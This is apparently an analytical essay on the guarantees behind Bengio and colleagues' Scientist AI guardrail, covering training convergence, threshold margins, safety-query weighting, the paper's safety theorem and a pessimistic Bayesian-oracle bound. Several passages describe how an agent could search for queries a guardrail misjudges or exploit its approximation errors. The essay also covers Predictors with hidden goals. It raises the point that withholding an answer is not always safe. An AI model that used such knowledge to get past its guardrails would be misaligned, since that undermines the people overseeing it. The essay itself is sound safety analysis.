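Nobody can prove that a valve change will or won't harm anyone, so the operator has to rely on a forecast. Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough training, the Scientist AI Predictor's forecasts would be close to the Bayesian posterior on almost every query that users ask. They start from the training objective, assume that training succeeds, and conclude that overconfident answers become rare.

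### From the training objective to epistemic caution

Let J be the training objective, which must reach zero at the posterior and nowhere else. Bengio and colleagues require this but do not give a complete algorithm that achieves it. If J is a weighted average of the excess log loss on each query, every query needs a positive weight. Otherwise, the Predictor could give any answer to a query with zero weight without changing J.

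Real training stops before J reaches zero, so the next premise (Assumption 4.13 in the paper) describes how the Predictor improves. Let Q_t be the Predictor after t steps of training. The premise is that there are tolerances δ_t that shrink to zero, as does the share of deployment queries on which Q_t is off by more than δ_t. This is called convergence in probability. For example, the Predictor might be off by more than 0.1 on 5% of queries at one stage, and by more than 0.01 on 0.5% of queries later.

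The conclusion is about epistemic caution, which came up earlier with a tolerance of 0.1. For any tolerance ρ between 0 and 1, a query is a failure if the Predictor's answer is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 but the posterior is more than ρ away from that same value. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of deployment queries that are failures shrinks to zero.

The proof has two steps:

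1. On every failure, the Predictor's answer and the posterior are more than ρ/2 apart.
2. The tolerance δ_t eventually falls below ρ/2. From then on, every failure is a query on which the Predictor is off by more than δ_t, and the share of such queries shrinks to zero by assumption.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The conclusion is weaker than the assumption because it covers only confident answers. For example, if the Predictor returns 0.5 where the posterior is 0.95, that does not count as a failure at any ρ.

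In a remark after the proof, Bengio and colleagues write that "the guarantee we provide is distributional", so it still allows overconfidence on rare queries. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails in an experiment under new conditions.

### What changes when training stops

If J reaches zero, the answer to every query with a positive weight is right. If training stops at an average excess loss of ε, a query with weight w has an excess loss of at most ε/w. This is the earlier limit for a rare class, applied to a class containing one query. Guaranteeing that an answer is within 0.1 of the posterior requires an excess loss of at most 0.02 nats on that query. For a query with a weight of one in a billion, ε must therefore be at most 2 × 10⁻¹¹ nats.

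Most possible queries have a much smaller weight than that. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, and at most a billion of them can have a weight of one in a billion or more. With enough training, the error on every query may become small, but the operator can't tell from ε whether training has been long enough for a particular query.

The premise also concerns deployment queries, whereas J is an average over training queries. This difference does not matter in the limit if the deployment distribution is fixed and every deployment query has a positive training weight. A finite set of queries then makes up at least 99.9% of deployment, and the error on each of them goes to zero as J does. The same argument works for any percentage below 100%, so the premise follows.

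At a finite stage, the guarantee depends on the density ratios between deployment and training. If no query is more than 20 times as common in deployment as in training, the share of deployment queries that are off by more than δ is at most 10ε/δ². With ε = 0.0001 nats, up to 10% of deployment queries could be off by more than 0.1. With ε = 0.01 nats, the bound exceeds 100% and rules nothing out for any δ below about 0.32.

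The argument also requires that the deployment distribution not depend on the Predictor. If an agent searches for schedules that the current Predictor misjudges, the distribution changes with each version of the Predictor. The agent could find a bad answer every time, even as the share of training queries with bad answers shrinks. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from the paper's scope.

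### Margins for a guardrail

A guardrail compares a probability with a threshold, so an operator can allow for error by lowering the threshold. Suppose the Predictor is off by at most 0.04 on 99% of queries, and the operator wants to approve only changes with a posterior probability of harm below 0.1. The guardrail should then approve a change only if the Predictor returns less than 0.06. Bengio and colleagues use this reasoning to justify decisions based on approximate answers.

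The 99% refers to all queries, not just the ones the guardrail approves. If the guardrail approves one query in five, all the misjudged queries could be among them, so up to 5% of approvals could be wrong. The margin also doesn't protect against large errors. If the Predictor returns 0.005 where the posterior is 0.5, the guardrail approves the change unless its cut-off is 0.005 or lower.

The proposal's guardrail estimates the probability p of harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a threshold α or more. Small errors in the estimated probabilities therefore matter when harm is unlikely.

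Suppose the posterior probability that a town is poisoned is 0.005 if the system releases an answer and 0.0001 if it doesn't, so releasing the answer raises the log-odds by 3.9. If the Predictor returns 0.0001 in both cases, the guardrail registers no increase and releases the answer. The Predictor's error for the release case is only 0.0049, with an excess loss of 0.015 nats. When the harm is catastrophic, the error therefore has to be small compared with the probability of harm, a much stricter condition than being within 0.04.

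Small increases in the risk of harm can also add up over a long deployment, even if the Predictor matches the posterior exactly. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases add, the probability of harm rises from 0.0001 to 0.69. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a developer has to check or assume that the whole deployment is safe under the posterior. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers.

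A budget of 1 spread evenly over 1,000 answers allows an increase of 0.001 per answer. When the probability of harm is 0.0001, an error of that size in the log-odds adds only about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats of excess loss, which is too little to detect with any realistic measurement of average loss.

### Extra weight for safety queries

Bengio and colleagues also require safety queries, which are the guardrail's questions about harm, to have a total weight of at least τ in the training objective. The designer chooses τ. The safety queries must cover every answer whose release could change the probability of the specified harm.

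If J is the average excess log loss, the limit for a query class applies to safety queries as a group, with τ in place of p:

mean excess loss over safety queries ≤ ε/τ

If one in a million ordinary queries is a safety query, raising the training weight of safety queries to 10% lowers this limit by a factor of 100,000. But the guarantee is still an average over the safety queries. The table shows what this average implies for smaller groups when τ is 10% and outputs are clipped at 0.001 and 0.999. The last column gives the ε needed for a mean excess loss of 0.02 nats, which limits the root-mean-square error in probability to 0.1.

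| Group | Training weight | Limit on mean excess loss when ε = 0.01 | ε needed for a limit of 0.02 nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All safety queries | 10% | 0.1 nats | 0.002 |
| A topic that makes up 1% of them | 0.1% | vacuous | 0.00002 |
| A single query that makes up one in a million of them | 10⁻⁷ | vacuous | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

Even across the whole group of safety queries, a mean excess loss of 0.1 nats allows the Predictor to be off by 0.5 on as many as 20% of them. A developer could give contamination questions their own minimum weight, but that group would still contain rare kinds of contamination.

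It is also hard to know which queries belong in the safety group, because deciding whether an answer could affect the harm requires a prediction. For example, the answer to a question about the age of a pipe could lead an engineer to open the wrong valve, even though the question may seem harmless.

Answers to safety queries are also difficult to check, because the queries concern what would happen if the system gave a particular answer. In most cases the system never gives that answer, so there is no outcome to observe. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes ensuring accurate answers to these counterfactual queries as an open problem.

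### Harms that need many errors and harms that need one

The paper's safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, without requiring the Predictor to be accurate on every query. The designer specifies a harm and a limit on the added risk. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of that harm by more than the limit, compared with a system that never answers.

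Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors into narrow bands with similar values of J. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's parameters are still random, and let C be the largest factor by which training can raise the share within a band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

This follows because the share in each band is at most C × R, so the average over bands is too. The difficult part is to show that C and R are small. The paper supports this with informal arguments and acknowledges that neither number can be calculated directly in practice. The case for a small C is that training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. (Whether a Predictor with hidden goals could keep its loss low is a separate question.)

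The case for a small R is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 healthy users for the chatbot to gradually harm them all. If 1% of Predictors in a band make each error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. But dependence could make an enormous difference to R. If 1% of Predictors lack a concept of gradual manipulation and therefore make all 10,000 errors together, R is at least 1%. Networks use the same parameters for every query, so related errors seem likely. Bengio and colleagues recognise that their argument weakens if the harmful errors tend to occur together in ways that barely affect the loss.

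A single wrong answer can cause some harms. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone proposes a valve schedule that would poison the town with probability 0.5. Without the schedule, the probability of poisoning is 0.0001. If the Predictor returns 0.005 for this schedule, the guardrail could approve it, which would raise the overall probability of poisoning to about 0.0051 and the log-odds by 3.9. If the limit on that increase is 1, this mistake alone makes the Predictor dangerous.

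The theorem still applies, but we no longer have a good reason to expect R to be small. If 1% of Predictors make this mistake, R is at least 1%. Considering only Predictors with a low loss doesn't help much, because if the query has a training weight of one in a billion, the mistake adds only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ nats to J.

An appendix to the paper gives a geometric argument that R is small. It treats a Predictor's errors as a random direction in a space with one dimension for each query. Very few directions produce a harm that requires large errors in many particular dimensions. But adding dimensions doesn't make a harm rarer if it requires a large error in only one, because the error on any one query is still approximately normally distributed. The probability that it is at least five times its typical size stays at about 6 in 10 million.

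The paper's formula gives an upper limit of about 5 × 10⁻¹³ for this probability, which is too low. The formula seems to reverse the two arguments of a KL divergence, and swapping them gives a valid limit of about 3 × 10⁻⁵. The mistake doesn't affect the main theorem. But if any one of a million answers could cause the harm by itself, there is about a 25% chance that the Predictor underestimates at least one of them by five times the typical error.

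Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes that result from too little data or computation. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also lists one-off honest mistakes among the risks its safety case doesn't cover, and describes the case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. This scope is reasonable for a theorem about hidden goals, but an operator could lose a town to an honest mistake as well as to an error caused by a hidden goal.

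The paper contains a simpler result that covers single mistakes. As the Predictor approaches the posterior, the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior itself. But this holds only in the limit, and only if a guardrail that uses the posterior is safe enough.

### A bound that holds in every context

An earlier proposal offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on how often a query occurs. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, base a guardrail on the most pessimistic of the plausible theories about the world. It works as follows:

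1. List the possible theories and give each one a prior probability. Each theory assigns a probability to any observation, and to harm in any context.
2. Update the probabilities as data arrive.
3. Keep every theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all the more probable ones.
4. Find the highest probability of harm under any of the remaining theories, and reject the action if it is above a threshold.

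For example, suppose there are three theories about a pipe.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 90% | 0.001 |
| Slightly corroded | 9.9% | 0.05 |
| Badly corroded | 0.1% | 0.5 |

The average over the posterior is about 0.006. With α = 0.0005, the guardrail keeps all three theories and uses 0.5. With α = 0.01, it drops the last theory and uses 0.05.

The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list and α to be less than δ times that theory's prior. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the guardrail's estimate in any context. If the true theory is that the pipe is badly corroded, and its prior was 2%, an α of 0.0005 is small enough for a 95% guarantee.

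The proof shows that the guardrail is unlikely ever to drop the true theory. As data arrive, the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior does not increase on average. By a form of Markov's inequality that covers all times at once, the chance that this reciprocal ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior always stays above δ times the theory's prior, and therefore above α.

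Here δ is the probability that the data are misleading, not the share of queries on which the bound fails. If the data aren't misleading, the bound holds for every query, including one chosen by an adversary. The bound also limits the true probability of harm, whereas the accuracy argument shows only that the Predictor is close to the posterior.

However, the guardrail may reject too many actions. Bengio and colleagues tested it on an agent that chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps. Each action gave a random reward, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode. Ten hidden yes-or-no values determined the average rewards, so there were 1,024 theories, and the researchers could calculate the posterior exactly.

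With equal priors, a 95% guarantee in this experiment needs an α below 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true harm probability of 0.5. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior average.

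### If the true theory is missing

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on this result, argues that the bound provides no protection if the true theory isn't on the list, even if a theory on the list comes close. It adds that checking whether the list is adequate would require the same knowledge of the world that the guarantee was supposed to replace.

The first point is right about the harm bound. For independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the listed theories closest to the truth in KL divergence. But a theory can be close on average and wrong about one kind of valve change, so the problem of average error returns.

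One response is to make the list extremely broad, as the 2026 paper does by considering causal models written in language, mathematics or code of any length, with a prior that favours shorter descriptions. The breadth makes it more plausible that the list contains the truth. The approach also largely answers the note's objection that the proof works only for a countable list, because computer programs are countable.

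But a list this broad makes the bound much less useful. Suppose the prior halves with each extra bit of description, and the true theory takes 1,000 bits. Its prior is then about 10⁻³⁰¹, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³.

A theory can agree with the true theory on all past data but also predict that the next valve change will poison the town. If this addition takes 200 bits, the theory's posterior is about 10⁻⁶⁰ times that of the true theory. Unless the true theory's own posterior is tiny, the guardrail keeps the pessimistic theory and rejects the change. It could reject every other proposal for the same reason. Learners that answer only when all hypotheses agree have the same problem.

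The guarantee also assumes exact posteriors. One of the paper's authors introduced it in a forum post, also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, and expected many readers to object that obtaining a Bayesian oracle is the hard part. In practice, a neural network would have to approximate the posterior. If it gives the true theory a posterior of 0.000001 instead of 0.001, the guardrail in the pipe example drops that theory and the guarantee fails. Bengio and colleagues list approximation error as an open problem, including the possibility that an agent learns to exploit it.

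### Confidence estimates and abstention

Bengio raised the same problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Neural networks will always make some mistakes, and an agent much more capable than its guardrail could find the questions the guardrail gets wrong. Part of his response is that the Predictor would also estimate how reliable each answer is, and the system would reject questions with unreliable answers.

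The 2026 paper describes how this could work. Given a fixed dataset, the statement "the posterior probability of harm is below 0.1" is either true or false, even if nobody has enough computing power to find out which. The Predictor can therefore estimate the probability that the statement is true. If it estimates the probability of harm at 0.05 but the probability that this statement is true at only 0.6, that is a reason for the guardrail to withhold approval.

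This should catch errors that the Predictor can detect. But the reliability estimate comes from the same network and has the same kind of average guarantee. Suppose the Predictor is badly wrong on 1% of proposals and its reliability estimates catch 90% of those errors. Then 0.1% of all proposals contain an undetected error, and an agent that draws 1,000 proposals at random has a 63% chance of including at least one of these.

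Slower reasoning could reduce the number of errors. The design includes an Explainer, a model that generates hypotheses relevant to a query, and the Predictor can average its answer over them. If the hypothesis of corrosion appears in 5% of the Explainer's samples, 20 independent samples have a 64% chance of including it at least once, but more samples won't help if the Explainer never generates it.

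*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, which responds to an earlier version of the proposal, objects that a system that only observes can't learn which events cause which, because conditional probabilities alone don't identify the correct causal model, however much data there is. A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to supply, such as that causes usually come before their effects. The training data would also include the results of experiments others have carried out.

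When the data still fit several causal models, the posterior averages over them. Even if the Predictor matches the posterior exactly, the operator may be unable to determine from its output whether opening a valve causes contamination or merely tends to coincide with it.

For cases like this, Bengio and colleagues recommend wide margins and abstention when uncertainty is large. They assume that withholding an answer is the safe option, and note that situations where it isn't need a separate analysis. For example, if contaminated water is already in the pipes and the proposed valve change would flush it out, a guardrail that withholds approval leaves people drinking it.
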